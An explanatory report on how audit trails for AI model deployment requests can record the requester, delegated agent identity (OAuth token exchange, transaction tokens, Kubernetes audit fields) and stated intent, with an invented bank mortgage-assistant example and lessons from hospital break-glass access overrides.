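# Audit Trails for AI Model Deployment Requests

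## What is an audit trail for a deployment request?

An audit trail for a deployment request is a chronological record of how a particular AI model came into service. It shows who requested the model, their stated purpose, who approved or refused the request, and what hardware, permissions and running time the platform granted. A change to a running model, such as a new version or a wider audience, also counts as a deployment request and has its own entries. The record is for people who were not there at the time, such as a colleague investigating a complaint, an internal auditor, a regulator or sometimes a court.

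### What happens when somebody deploys a model

A trained model is a large file of numbers. Before other software can use it, someone has to load it onto machines and give it an address that the software can call. Google Cloud, for example, calls this address an endpoint, and its documentation describes deployment as the step that ties physical resources to the model so that it can respond quickly. An endpoint can hold several models, and the same model can be deployed to more than one endpoint, so a record that names only the model does not identify the deployment.

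According to Google Cloud's reference page *gcloud ai endpoints deploy-model*, an engineer using the deploy command can set the model, the machine type, the number and type of accelerators (the chips, usually GPUs, that do the model's arithmetic), the minimum and maximum number of copies, and the share of traffic that each deployed model receives. The engineer can also set a service account, which is an identity for a program rather than a person. The command has no option for the purpose of the deployment or the name of an approver.

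Google Cloud's *Deploy a model to an endpoint* tells engineers to ask a project administrator for a role that lets them deploy. Because the role is a standing permission, it shows that an engineer was able to deploy models in that project, but not that anyone agreed to deploy a specific model on specific hardware for specific customers. Evidence of that agreement has to come from a ticket, form, approval tool or email, and somebody has to connect it to the deployment.

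### A request from submission to shutdown

In an invented example, a team at a bank wants to try a mortgage assistant on 5% of customers. An AI agent working for the team submits a deployment request for eight GPUs for 30 days, and the platform grants four GPUs for 14 days. The situation is familiar in this literature. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), for example, describes a hypothetical bank whose mortgage assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable product. The bank's investigators then need to know which version was live and who approved it, and the paper notes that in many current deployments this information is scattered across tools, configuration files and email threads.

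When the agent submits a request, it sends the platform the model version, the hardware and time the team wants, the share of customers the model will reach, and a statement of purpose. The team is the requester, since the agent acts on its behalf, so a record that stores only the agent's identity omits the requester.

An approver then accepts the request, refuses it, or accepts a smaller version. The approver may be a manager, a risk committee or, for small requests, an automatic rule. The trail should include refusals as well as approvals. Otherwise, nobody can see when a team has been refused, reworded its purpose and tried again.

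Allocation is done by the platform operator, meaning the people who run the machines and the scheduling software they use. They assign specific GPUs on specific machines, and may assign less than the approver allowed, for instance if other work is already using the hardware. Then the model runs and customers use it.

Deployments usually change after they start. The bank's team may want a newer version of the model, different instructions for it, two more weeks, or 20% of customers instead of 5%. Each of these is a new deployment request about the same deployment. Ojewale and colleagues want a reviewer to be able to tell whether a disputed outcome occurred during a limited pilot, a partial rollout or a full deployment. A reviewer can do this only if the audit trail has an entry for every expansion.

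At shutdown the operator takes back the GPUs and withdraws the permissions. For the bank, this should happen when the 14 days run out. If the assistant is still answering customers on day 15, either somebody approved an extension or something went wrong, and an auditor should be able to tell from the trail which it was.

The auditor reads the record afterwards and should have had no part in the decisions. In a small firm, one engineer may submit, approve and allocate the same request. An audit trail can show when this happens but cannot prevent it.

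### Logs, audit trails and documentation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a log, in its glossary of security terms, as a record of the events occurring within an organisation's systems and networks. It defines an *audit trail* more narrowly, as a chronological record from which a reader can reconstruct the activities that led to an operation, from inception to final result. Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. NIST's *audit log* entry covers any "chronological record of system activities", whether or not a reader could reconstruct an operation from it.

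In practice, an audit trail differs from a log by including decisions. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) distinguish between records *from* a system, which describe how it functioned, and records *about* it, which describe how people commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it. They also note that software can capture some records automatically, but people must write down others, such as the reason for an action. A log is a record from the system, while an audit trail for a deployment request needs to link such records with records about the system.

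Many cloud services keep what they call an audit log, which lists every management command, the account that issued it and the time. In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, a survey of the documentation of 47 software-delivery and AI platforms, Azarang (2026) did not count these logs as approval records because they record commands without showing that anyone approved them. The distinction is fair, because an entry showing that the agent's service account deployed a model would look the same whether or not the agent had approval.

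Documentation describes a model rather than a particular deployment of it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed releasing each model with a one- to two-page model card that lists its developer, version, intended uses, out-of-scope uses, and performance for different groups of people. Any number of organisations might then deploy the model, and the card's text stays the same when one of them does.

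| Record | What a reader can learn about the bank's assistant | What the reader cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Log | When did the four GPUs begin serving it? | Who agreed to that, and for what purpose? |
| Model card | What uses did the model's developer have in mind? | Who put it in front of 5% of this bank's customers? |
| Audit trail | Who approved four GPUs for 14 days, and what had the team asked for? | Did the assistant's advice cause a customer's loss? |

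Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge the limit in the last cell. A trail establishes the order of events, but causation remains a matter of interpretation. Some newer designs try to capture more. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the Provenance-Centric Agentic System, which records each step's dependencies in a graph as the step runs, so that a reviewer can ask what caused an action as well as what happened. That would help to show which approval an agent relied on when it deployed the assistant, but it would not settle why a customer chose the wrong mortgage.

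### Why the requester, the stated intent and the grant belong together

An audit trail for a deployment request has to preserve the requester, the stated intent and the permission granted. Any one of these proves little on its own.

If the bank recorded only the requester's identity, an auditor would know that the mortgage team had made a request, but not which model it had asked for or whether the approver had refused, agreed in full or agreed to half.

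The stated intent is a claim by an interested party, and it can become misleading even if nobody lies. The team may honestly describe a pilot, then open the assistant to more customers after a good first week. The intent is still worth keeping because a deployment's risk depends on its use. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) notes that a medical device's intended use determines how strictly its maker must control the design, and that the same algorithm may carry drastically different risks if it identifies tumours rather than cats. An allocation record may not show that difference, since four GPUs that serve mortgage guidance can look identical to four that serve an internal search tool.

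The grant is the strongest evidence of the three because it records what the platform did, not what somebody said. But a grant can be exactly what a reviewer would expect and still have no valid basis. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) argues that an AI agent can choose the expected action while relying on a draft, an expired waiver or an exception from a neighbouring domain, and that ordinary success metrics will score the result as correct. In the paper's test, on a purpose-built set of documents, a plain retrieval system and a governed one both selected every expected action, but they differed in whether they cited records that had no authority over the decision. The test cannot show how often this happens in real organisations, but it does show that the difference would not have been visible from the outcome alone.

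Much of what an auditor wants to know is how the three differ and why. The bank's team asked for eight GPUs and received four. Nobody could tell from the grant alone that the number had been reduced, or whether this was because an approver had doubts about the assistant or because the operator had run short of GPUs. An auditor can check "5% of customers" only by comparing it with the traffic share that the platform actually set.

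### Where the idea comes from

The term and most of the practices around it come from computer security. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) is an early landmark, and Anderson generally gets credit for the idea of using audit trails to detect intruders. In 1983 the US Department of Defense issued criteria for judging how far a computer system could be trusted with classified information. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987) explains the audit requirements in those criteria. Records had to be detailed enough to trace an event to the individual who acted "or on whose behalf the actions were taken", a phrase that fits the bank's agent and its team fairly well.

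The guide also lists the information that every record had to contain at the lowest audited level of security. The list includes the date and time, the identity on whose behalf the program was operating, the type of event, and whether it succeeded or failed, but not its purpose. Presumably nobody needed the purpose, because such systems decided access by a person's clearance and not by a stated reason. An audit trail for deployment requests built from ordinary security logging will also lack it.

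Bishop (1989), in *A Model of Security Monitoring*, modelled logging, which keeps a record, and auditing, which examines it, as separate activities. NIST's 1995 handbook, *An Introduction to Computer Security*, warned that even the best audit trail has limited value if nobody reviews it in time.

AI researchers took up the idea around 2020, concerned less about intruders than about organisations that could not explain their own systems. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) listed the lack of traceable records, from problem definition through to operation, as an obstacle to accountability, and described audit trails as not yet a mature mechanism for AI. In the same year, Raji and colleagues proposed an internal audit that leaves a "transparency trail" of documents at each step of development. Their audit opens with a product or request document that sets out what the client wants. This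 document is perhaps the closest precursor to the deployment request, although it concerns a product to be built rather than a block of machine time. *Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) then argued that tracing a system means establishing how it worked, how people created it and for what purpose, the last of which was absent from the 1987 list.

In January 2026, Ojewale and colleagues combined these strands in a proposal for a tamper-evident trail, one in which later alterations leave detectable signs. It would cover a language model's whole life, from training data to incident response, and tie technical events to approvals and waivers. For the deployment stage, they want the trail to link the approved version to a specific deployment and to record the settings that shape its behaviour, who can modify it or roll it back, and the decision to go live, including any limits on scope. They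 do not list the amount of hardware.

Other proposals treat deployment as one part of a larger record. *Enhancing Transparency and Traceability in Healthcare AI* (2025) describes the AI Product Passport, a healthcare project with separate screens for models, quality assurance and deployment. The deployment screen holds details of the environment, the status and any known issues. *AI System Documentation* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, quotes a respondent to the agency's public consultation on AI accountability who wanted deployers to record what they deployed, what had changed since development and what problems they met. Neither list includes what the deployer originally asked for.

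No settled standard fills the gap. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for records that connect a user's request, the human approval and the final action in one recoverable chain. It finds such a requirement for vehicle software, but none for agents in power systems, robotics or communication networks. An international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is being developed, partly to support Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the standard had reached its final draft. It covers the logging of events in AI systems, according to *Artificial intelligence – AI system logging*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN, but much of a deployment request happens before there is a running system to log.

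Existing tools also differ in what they record. Azarang found that 13 of 20 platforms for building and releasing ordinary software record the approver and time of a deployment by default, compared with 8 of 27 platforms for serving models and running agents. The second figure is less certain, since two separate rounds of grading agreed on only 16 of those 27 platforms before Azarang reconciled them. The survey also covers what vendors document, which may not be everything their products do. Azarang reports that several platforms record who requested a deployment but not who approved it.

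## How can the record establish who made the request?

A deployment request can carry three identities, so an auditor may still not know who wanted the model even if the platform attaches an identity to every request. The first is the credential, the proof of identity the sender presents, such as a password, a key or a signed token. The second is the program that sent the request, which in the bank's case is an AI agent. The third is the requester, the person or organisation on whose behalf the program acts.

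A platform authenticates a request by checking its credential, which can establish that the credential is valid and which account it belongs to. Linking that account to a program, and the program to a person, requires other records, which the platform may not keep.

### How shared credentials hide the requester

Suppose the bank's mortgage, fraud and marketing teams all reach the platform with the same API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request. The log will show the same key for all three, so an auditor cannot tell from it which team asked for the mortgage assistant. The request may also have come from outside those teams. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post on agent identity, warns that static API keys "do not prove identity", since any person or service that gets hold of one can use it. It adds that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files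 and logs.

A service account is more informative if only one program uses it, because the log then identifies the program. But if a dozen employees give instructions to the same agent, the log will show the same account name for all of them. This is probably common, since enterprises have many more machine identities than human ones. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) gives a ratio of more than 80 to 1, but it takes that figure from earlier sources and elsewhere gives one as high as 144 to 1, so the ratio is a rough indication at best.

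When an employee runs an agent under their own user account, the log records the agent's actions as the employee's, including actions the employee may not know about. NIST objects that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to hold someone to an action they later deny. An auditor who finds an employee's name in a log must therefore still check whether an agent could have used the account.

If the requester is a cloud company's customer rather than its employee, the credential identifies a customer account. How much that account reveals about the requester depends on how well the company checked who opened it.

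### Identity fields in a Kubernetes audit event

Many platforms serve models on Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines. Its central component, the API server, can write an audit event for each request it handles. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, these events let administrators answer questions such as "who initiated it?" But the server logs no events unless an administrator supplies a policy file, and it skips any request that matches none of the file's rules.

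Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*, the reference for version 1.36, lists the fields. Four of them bear on identity.

| Field | What it holds | How far an auditor can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| user | The identity that the server authenticated | Well, unless several people share the credential or someone has stolen it |
| impersonatedUser | Another identity that the authenticated user acted as | The client picks the identity, but the server has to authorise the choice |
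| sourceIPs | The network addresses that the request came from and passed through | Only the last address, because the client can set the others |
| userAgent | The client's description of its own software | Not at all |

The documentation warns about the last two fields. The client can set every source address except the last "arbitrarily", because the server copies the earlier ones from the request's headers. The last address is normally that of the machine connected to the server, which may be a proxy that many teams use. According to the documentation, userAgent "must not be trusted". An event with "mortgage-agent" in that field shows only that some program sent that text.

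At the bank, the agent sends the request to Kubernetes through a deployment pipeline, a program that checks new software and installs it. If the pipeline uses its own service account, the `user` field will contain that account, and the event will identify neither the agent nor the employee. If the pipeline has permission to impersonate the employee, the event will contain the pipeline under `user` and the employee under `impersonatedUser`. The agent will still be missing, because the event has only two identity fields for the employee, the agent and the pipeline.

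The bank could record the agent's name in annotations, short labels that server plug-ins can add to an event. It would have to write the plug-in and decide where the name comes from. The labels would still cover only the pipeline's own request, because Kubernetes' controllers then create the running copies under their own accounts.

### Delegation with OAuth token exchange

A more general solution is to put the whole chain into the credential. OAuth is a family of standards that let a program use a service for somebody without holding that person's password. The program instead presents a token, usually a short signed document issued by an authorization server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes a method of trading one token for another as a request passes between programs. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops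 internet standards, and distinguishes two arrangements. In impersonation, a program receives a token that makes it indistinguishable from the person. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both the program and the person.

For the bank, delegation could go like this:

1. The employee signs in and receives a token whose subject, in a field called "sub", is the employee. The token may also have a "may_act" field, which names the agent as a program that may act for them.
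2. The agent sends this token to the authorization server as the subject token, together with an actor token that identifies the agent itself.
3. The server checks both and issues a new token. The subject is still the employee, and an "act" field names the agent.
4. The agent calls the deployment pipeline with the new token.
5. The pipeline makes an exchange of its own, with the agent's token as the subject token and its own as the actor token. It then presents the result to the platform.

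With the technical fields left out, the final token would contain this:

```
{
  "sub": "employee-417@bank.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "deployment-pipeline",
    "act": {
      "sub": "mortgage-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The chain reads from the inside out. The most deeply nested actor, the agent, acted first, and the outermost one, the pipeline, is acting now. The same request would look quite different under the other arrangements:

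| How the bank sends the request | Employee identified? | Agent identified? | Pipeline identified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All teams share one API key | No | No | No |
| The agent deploys directly from the employee's account | Yes, as if acting alone | No | Not involved |
| The pipeline uses its own service account | No | No | Yes |
| The pipeline impersonates the employee in Kubernetes | Yes | No | Yes |
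| The pipeline presents a token with nested actors | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row depends on several choices. The actor token is optional, but Jones and colleagues point out that delegation is impossible without one. An agent that submits only the employee's token can obtain only an impersonation token, which leaves the agent out of the chain. Even when both tokens are present, the authorization server's policy determines whether the new token names both parties.

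The standard also requires a service to base its access decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Any prior actors are "informational only", so a platform that follows this rule could not cite the agent's involvement as a reason to refuse the bank's request. The agent's name is still useful to an auditor, but only if the bank records it. A Kubernetes event has no field for nested actors, so the bank would need to log the chain at the pipeline or at the platform's entrance. It should log the token's contents rather than the token itself, because anyone who found a live token in a log might be able to use it.

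Two proposals from 2026 address gaps in the standard. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a chain across several exchanges. It defines six profiles, which differ among other things in how much of the chain a service sees. Under a profile with partial disclosure, the platform's copy of the chain might omit the agent, and an auditor would have to ask for the authorization server's records. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards do not classify actors by type. A reader of the bank's token can guess from the names that one actor is an AI agent and the other a pipeline, but no field confirms it. Both proposals are individual drafts that the IETF has not adopted as standards, and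 the first version of McGuinness's draft had an expiry date of 1 November.

Even a complete chain shows only that the agent had authority to deploy the model, just as a standing permission would. To show that the employee asked for the deployment, an auditor would need other evidence, such as the instruction the employee gave the agent.

### Transaction tokens

Once the platform accepts a request, several internal services may handle it. One might check the team's budget, another find GPUs, and another set the share of customers who get the model. If each service receives only the identity of the service before it, the employee's identity is lost after the first step, and a compromised service could invent or alter requests.

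Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, propose a token for this situation. The platform's entry point sends the incoming credential to a dedicated token service, which issues a signed token for this one transaction. Each internal service checks the signature and passes the token on unchanged. For the bank's request, the main fields could be:

- "txn": a unique identifier for the transaction
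- "sub": the employee
- "req_wl": the internal program that asked for the token, here the platform's entry point
- "scope": the purpose of the transaction, as narrowly as the platform can express it
- "tctx": details that must not change on the way, such as eight GPUs, 30 days and 5% of customers

A service that changed eight GPUs to 80 would invalidate the token's signature. If every service also logs the "txn" value, an auditor can use it as a correlation identifier to find the entries in different logs that belong to one request. The tokens last only minutes, but the bank's grant lasts 14 days, so the platform has to copy these details into the audit trail when the request arrives.

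The signature on a transaction token does not prove that the named employee signed in. The token service takes the subject from whatever the calling program submits, and Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow this to be an unsigned object that the program wrote itself. They also describe an internal program that starts a scheduled task and impersonates a user it selects from available information. The token service must authenticate the program and check that it may obtain such a token, but the draft lets each organisation set the policy for that check. Two valid tokens could therefore name the same employee, one because the employee signed in and the other because a program selected them for a scheduled task. To tell these apart, an auditor needs the type of credential behind each token, which the token service has and would have to log.

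This proposal is further along than the drafts on actor chains. An IETF working group has reached consensus on it, and the latest version dates from 30 July 2026. The working group aims to submit it to the IETF's steering group in December 2026.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) extends the design to AI agents. The token identifies the employee and the agent that first received the employee's authority, and these entries stay fixed throughout the transaction. A new field, "agentic_ctx", identifies the agent now at work and counts the handovers. If the mortgage agent passed the job to a second agent that specialises in infrastructure, the new field would name the second agent and the count would rise from one to two. The count is reliable only if every agent asks for a replacement token before it calls the next service. Raut acknowledges that without such a rule the count is a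 lower bound. The extension also appears to conflict with the July version of the main draft, which tells programs to pass a token on exactly as they received it.

Raut also covers agents that start work by themselves, for example on a schedule. Such an agent signs in with its own credentials, so the token normally lists the agent as its subject and has no field identifying a human. The token service can look up the agent in a registry, but the minimum entry Raut recommends includes only an identifier and a readable name, not an owner. If the bank's agent renewed the mortgage assistant by itself on day 14, the record could meet this draft's standard for completeness without identifying a person. Raut's document is also an individual draft, and its May version was set to expire on 23 November 2026.

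### Wider proposals on agent identity

Tokens can carry a chain of identities, but an organisation still has to decide which agents exist, who may create them and who is responsible for them. Kurtz and Krawiecka's Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy, published in April 2026, is a framework for those decisions. It covers six domains: the life cycle of an identity, authentication, access, accountability, the supply chain, and conflicts between national rules. A companion list sets out 37 kinds of risk. Kurtz and Krawiecka regard every delegation from one agent to another as a potential gap in accountability, because organisations rarely verify these relationships cryptographically or assign responsibility for them. They apply this criticism to Agent2Agent, a protocol Google published in April 2025, in which each agent publishes a card listing its capabilities and authentication requirements.

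Kurtz and Krawiecka's taxonomy is a proposal, not a standard, and some of its supporting evidence is weak. They attribute the losses of $5.4 billion to $10 billion from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage to "a single ungoverned automated agent". A faulty update to security software caused the outage, and better records of who had requested what would hardly have prevented it. Their point about delegation does not depend on that example, and the bank's chain illustrates it well enough.

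NIST's work is more likely to produce something that organisations can install, but it is at an early stage. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly pose questions, including how to bind an agent's identity to a human's and how to trace an agent's actions back to a human authorisation. They want a possible project to link users to agents and agents to actions. One of their suggested use cases, AI agents in software deployment pipelines, is close to the bank's situation. The initial project would leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would help less with a cloud company's customers.

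The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In one response, two industry coalitions asked for records to show "clear differentiation between human intent and agent execution" (Kotz, *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*). A log that shows only the employee's account, or only the agent's, does not make that distinction.

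By mid-November NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, had published a summary of the comments and was taking further feedback on a rolling basis. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists a draft project description as a future step. The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI". The practice guide that Booth and colleagues envisage would come after the draft description and include worked examples built from commercial products.

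### Does every agent need a named human owner?

A popular proposal is to give each agent an owner. An opinion article in eCommerceNews Australia argues that every agent should have a named human owner accountable for its purpose and access. Surace, a commentator quoted in Enterprise Security Tech, makes much the same argument in response to government guidance from May 2026, which recommends that organisations treat each agent as a distinct identity. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), in its notice of that guidance, calls for strong identity management and human oversight. Neither recommendation requires one named person to own each agent. NIST is looser still and would bind an agent to "the user or system" that operates it.

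Naming an owner is most useful for agents that act by themselves. When a scheduled agent renews the mortgage assistant, there may be no employee in the chain, so an auditor who traces the request to the agent's identifier has nobody to question. An owner can explain why the agent exists and why it has permission to deploy models, and can switch it off.

The person listed as a machine identity's owner may be its owner in name only. If a bank had 80 machine identities per employee and divided them equally, nobody could follow what all of theirs did, even though most would be ordinary service accounts and not AI agents. People also change jobs, and a register can still name an engineer who left a year ago.

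NIST provides some indirect support for this worry. It writes that if agents ask for permission too often, people learn to click "allow" without reading, and the approvals then undermine the accountability they were supposed to provide. NIST bases this on attacks in which intruders send so many sign-in prompts that the victim eventually accepts one. That evidence concerns repeated prompts, not ownership, although an owner who has to approve access for dozens of agents is in a similar position. None of these sources measures how often owners are owners in name only.

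An alternative is to ask a person to confirm the specific request. A 2026 draft submitted to the IETF describes a service that can respond to an agent's request with a challenge. The agent takes the challenge to an authorization server, which obtains any approval it needs from a user, the resource's owner or an organisational authority, and then issues a transaction token as evidence. The bank's platform could use this to make the employee confirm eight GPUs for 30 days before it considered the request. That would be much better evidence than an entry in a register, but employees would start clicking by reflex again if the platform did it for every small change, so it makes more sense for requests that make a model available to customers.

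A bank can also make nominal ownership easier to spot by recording in its audit trail how many agents each owner has, when the owner last reviewed an agent's permissions, and whether the owner still works at the bank. An owner with 200 agents and no reviews in a year is probably nominal. Regular reviews are weaker evidence that ownership is real, since a person can complete them without much thought.

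On balance, the claim is sound for agents that can deploy models, as long as nobody treats the owner as the requester. The owner is responsible for the agent and its standing permissions, while the requester is responsible for a particular deployment. At the bank, the agent's owner might be an engineer on a central platform team that supports several departments. If the audit trail named only that engineer, an auditor investigating a mortgage complaint would contact someone who had never heard of the pilot.

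## How can the record capture what the requester intended?

Once an auditor knows who the requester was, they need to know what the requester wanted the model for. An audit trail can hold only stated intent, which is what the requester, or an agent acting for them, told the platform. (The EU AI Act's "intended purpose" is a separate legal term for the use a provider has in mind.) A platform can ask for stated intent as free text, as a code from a fixed list, or as a structured specification with limits that software can check.

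### The same request in three forms

In free text, the bank's request might read:

> We want to try the mortgage assistant on 5% of customers for 30 days, to find out whether it answers their questions well enough to offer it to everyone. It will explain our mortgages but will not recommend one. We expect to need eight GPUs.

As a code, it might be "customer pilot", which the agent picks from a list that also offers "internal test", "full release" and "urgent fix". A structured specification might look like this:

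```
purpose: customer-pilot
model: mortgage-assistant
max_gpus: 8
max_days: 30
max_customer_share: 5%
may_explain_products: yes
may_recommend_products: no
```

Only the free text gives the reason for the pilot, which is to decide whether to offer the assistant to everyone. An auditor can compare that reason with what the team did, but only by reading each request. Two auditors may also disagree about whether "explain our mortgages" covers comparing two mortgages.

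A code is much easier to search. An auditor can list every customer pilot that ran for more than 30 days, or find a team that calls everything an internal test. But a pilot of a fraud detector would have the same code as the mortgage assistant, so an auditor would learn very little about either from the code.

Software can check the specification's limits on GPUs, days and customers against the platform's own records, and raise an alarm on the day the team exceeds one. Somebody would have to read the assistant's conversations to check the last two lines, even though they look just as exact.

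Keeping all three versions makes sense, but they can disagree. If the text says 5% and the specification says 50%, the platform should send the request back before an approver sees it. Filling in all three by hand is also tedious, so the platform's developers may be tempted to have software derive the specification from the text.

### How well software translates plain language

Two studies from 2026 tested this kind of translation, but both dealt with where a program should run, not why someone wanted to run it.

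Islam and Calheiros (2026), in *Intent Engine*, describe a system that turns a sentence such as "keep CPU utilization below 65%" into a specification for scheduling software. It works in stages:

1. A language model extracts each constraint as a measure, a comparison and a value.
2. Ordinary code compares the constraints with a list of supported ones. It rejects the request if it finds something unsupported or impossible, such as a minimum above the maximum.
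3. If the request is relative, such as "the node with the lowest memory utilization", the system looks up recent measurements and the model fills in a number.
4. A final check covers the format, units and values.

The system then hands the specification to other software, which chooses the machine.

Islam and Calheiros tested the system on 716 requests, using measurements from a cluster of six small machines. They derived 216 requests from the cluster and used a language model to write the other 500 so that the wording would vary. The requests included 195 invalid ones, which were ambiguous, contradictory, malformed or unsupported.

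The main measure was the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the system's constraints that were correct and R is the share of the correct constraints that the system found. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, the system scored 0.941. The best prompting-only method scored 0.758 with the same model, and a parser with fixed rules scored 0.666. The system accepted 3 of the 195 invalid requests. A placement program found no machine or the wrong one in 2.1% of cases when it used the system's specifications, compared with 30.8% when it used those from the best prompting method.

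The system did worse on relative requests, scoring between 0.62 and 0.71 depending on the complexity of the request. Islam and Calheiros advise people to inspect a specification before any system-critical placement.

A more serious limitation for an audit trail is that the system supports constraints on location, processors, memory, storage and networks, but not on business goals or privacy. One request in the dataset is for a service "with the lowest carbon footprint and GDPR-compliant storage", and the correct output is an empty specification. This is reasonable for a scheduler that cannot act on either wish, but a platform that kept only the output would have no record of what the person asked for.

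In *Cluster Workload Allocation*, Sliwko and Mizeria-Pietraszko (2026) tested a looser approach on Kubernetes. A developer attaches a plain-language hint to a program, and a language model matches it to a list of 25 intents, such as preferring machines with GPUs or avoiding a certain zone. The model also rates the strength of each preference as 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5, depending on words such as "maybe" and "must". The scheduler adds up the weighted preferences for each machine and chooses the machine with the highest total.

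The researchers wrote 314 hints with correct answers and tested 11 models on them. The best, Amazon's Nova Premier, identified exactly the right set of preferences in 97.45% of hints, while a keyword-matching program did so in 29.62%. These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy somewhat, because the researchers used the same hints to refine their prompt. For Nova Pro, the model they used in the placement tests, the abstract reports a figure above 95%, but the results table gives 93.63%.

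The models were much worse at judging how strong a preference was, and none rated more than 72% of preferences correctly. The keyword program rated 73% correctly, although it had found far fewer preferences to rate. If the bank's team wrote that the assistant must not reach more than 5% of customers, a mistake of this kind in the translation might turn that firm condition into a mild preference.

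In one placement test, the hint specified that all copies of a program should run on a single machine and also that they must be spread across all zones. Standard Kubernetes, with both demands configured as firm rules, left the program waiting. The new scheduler found a compromise and ran the program. Sliwko and Mizeria-Pietraszko present this as a strength, which it may be for a scheduler, but an auditor who saw only the running program would not know that the developer had asked for two incompatible placements.

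Most models in these studies are smaller or older than the best available in late 2026, so error rates are probably lower now, but even a better model cannot recover a number the requester never gave.

### Why the original words belong beside the translation

Some of the content in a translation comes from the model rather than the requester. Sliwko and Mizeria-Pietraszko told their models to fill in 1.0 if they recognised a preference but could not extract its number. If a developer asked for a fast network, the record could therefore show a preference for one gigabit per second. Without the original hint, nobody could tell that the model had supplied the figure.

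Translations can also go out of date. In one of Islam and Calheiros' examples, a request for the machine with the "lowest current memory utilization" becomes a limit of 34.271%. That was correct for the measurements at the time, but another machine might have the lowest figure an hour later.

At the bank, the meaning can change when the employee tells the agent what the team wants, and again when the agent turns this into a deployment request. Suppose the employee asked for a month's trial on 5% of customers and left the choice of hardware to the agent. The eight GPUs in the request would then be the agent's estimate, and an auditor who asked the team why it wanted so many might get no useful answer.

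The audit trail should keep the employee's instruction, the agent's request and the resulting specification together. It should also identify the model and prompt that produced each translation, so an auditor can repeat it and check whether the result differs. Sliwko and Mizeria-Pietraszko recommend human-readable audit trails because even small misinterpretations can lead to significant scheduling errors.

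The bank also has to decide in advance whether the employee's words or the specification counts if the two conflict. The specification is a reasonable choice if the employee saw and confirmed it. If only the agent saw it, the employee's words are better evidence of what the team wanted.

### What happens when people have to give reasons

Hospitals have long required staff to explain unusual access to patient records, and their experience is a warning to anyone adding a "purpose" box to a form.

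Doctors sometimes need a record that the normal rules don't let them open. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis, explains that care is often unpredictable and that in a crisis, access to information takes precedence over privacy. Many systems therefore let clinicians override the rules, which is called "breaking the glass". *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* lists the usual safeguards: the clinician must give a justification, the system logs the access, and somebody reviews it afterwards.

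*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) describes a hospital where these safeguards failed. Staff used the exception route so often and so widely that Rostad and Edsberg no longer considered the uses exceptions. Auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because the log was huge and many of the recorded reasons were either predefined or uninformative. The informative reasons did help show which needs the ordinary access rules should have covered.

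The review *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff used self-authorisation to open about half of 100,000 patient records, and about 45% of users self-authorised. The study may be Rostad and Edsberg's, so the figures should not count as independent confirmation.

People can overuse overrides without acting in bad faith. Many hospitals keep medicines in automated cabinets, which nurses can override to take a drug before a pharmacist has checked the prescription. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, found that many studies described unnecessarily frequent overrides. The causes included queues, insufficient training and confusion about which overrides the rules allowed. The review includes a proposal to tie each override to a medical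 indication, so that administrators can see why nurses override the cabinets.

Fixed codes can replace empty or careless text, but a carelessly chosen code adds little information. Rostad and Edsberg counted predefined reasons among the obstacles to auditing. HL7, a body that sets standards for health data, publishes purpose-of-use codes for treatment, emergency treatment, payment and research, among others. Google Cloud can attach a justification code to each request to use a customer's encryption key, and the customer can refuse requests with certain codes.

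The bank's platform could easily develop the same problem. If "urgent fix" gets a model into service in an hour and "customer pilot" takes two weeks, teams will label a lot of their work urgent. The platform operator should track the share of requests that use each code, and treat a rising share of urgent ones as a sign that the normal route is too slow or that teams are avoiding it. AI agents may also make free text harder to judge, since an agent can write a fluent, specific-sounding purpose for any request.

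### Signed statements of intent for AI agents

The payments industry has a similar problem when an agent spends somebody's money while they are away. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, addresses it with signed documents called mandates.

AP2's *Core Concepts*, which covers an earlier version of the protocol, describes an *intent mandate*. The shopping agent drafts it and the user signs it cryptographically. It identifies the payer and payee and contains the permitted payment methods, the shopping criteria, an expiry time and the agent's understanding of the user's prompt. Because the agent paraphrases the prompt, the user's exact words may be missing.

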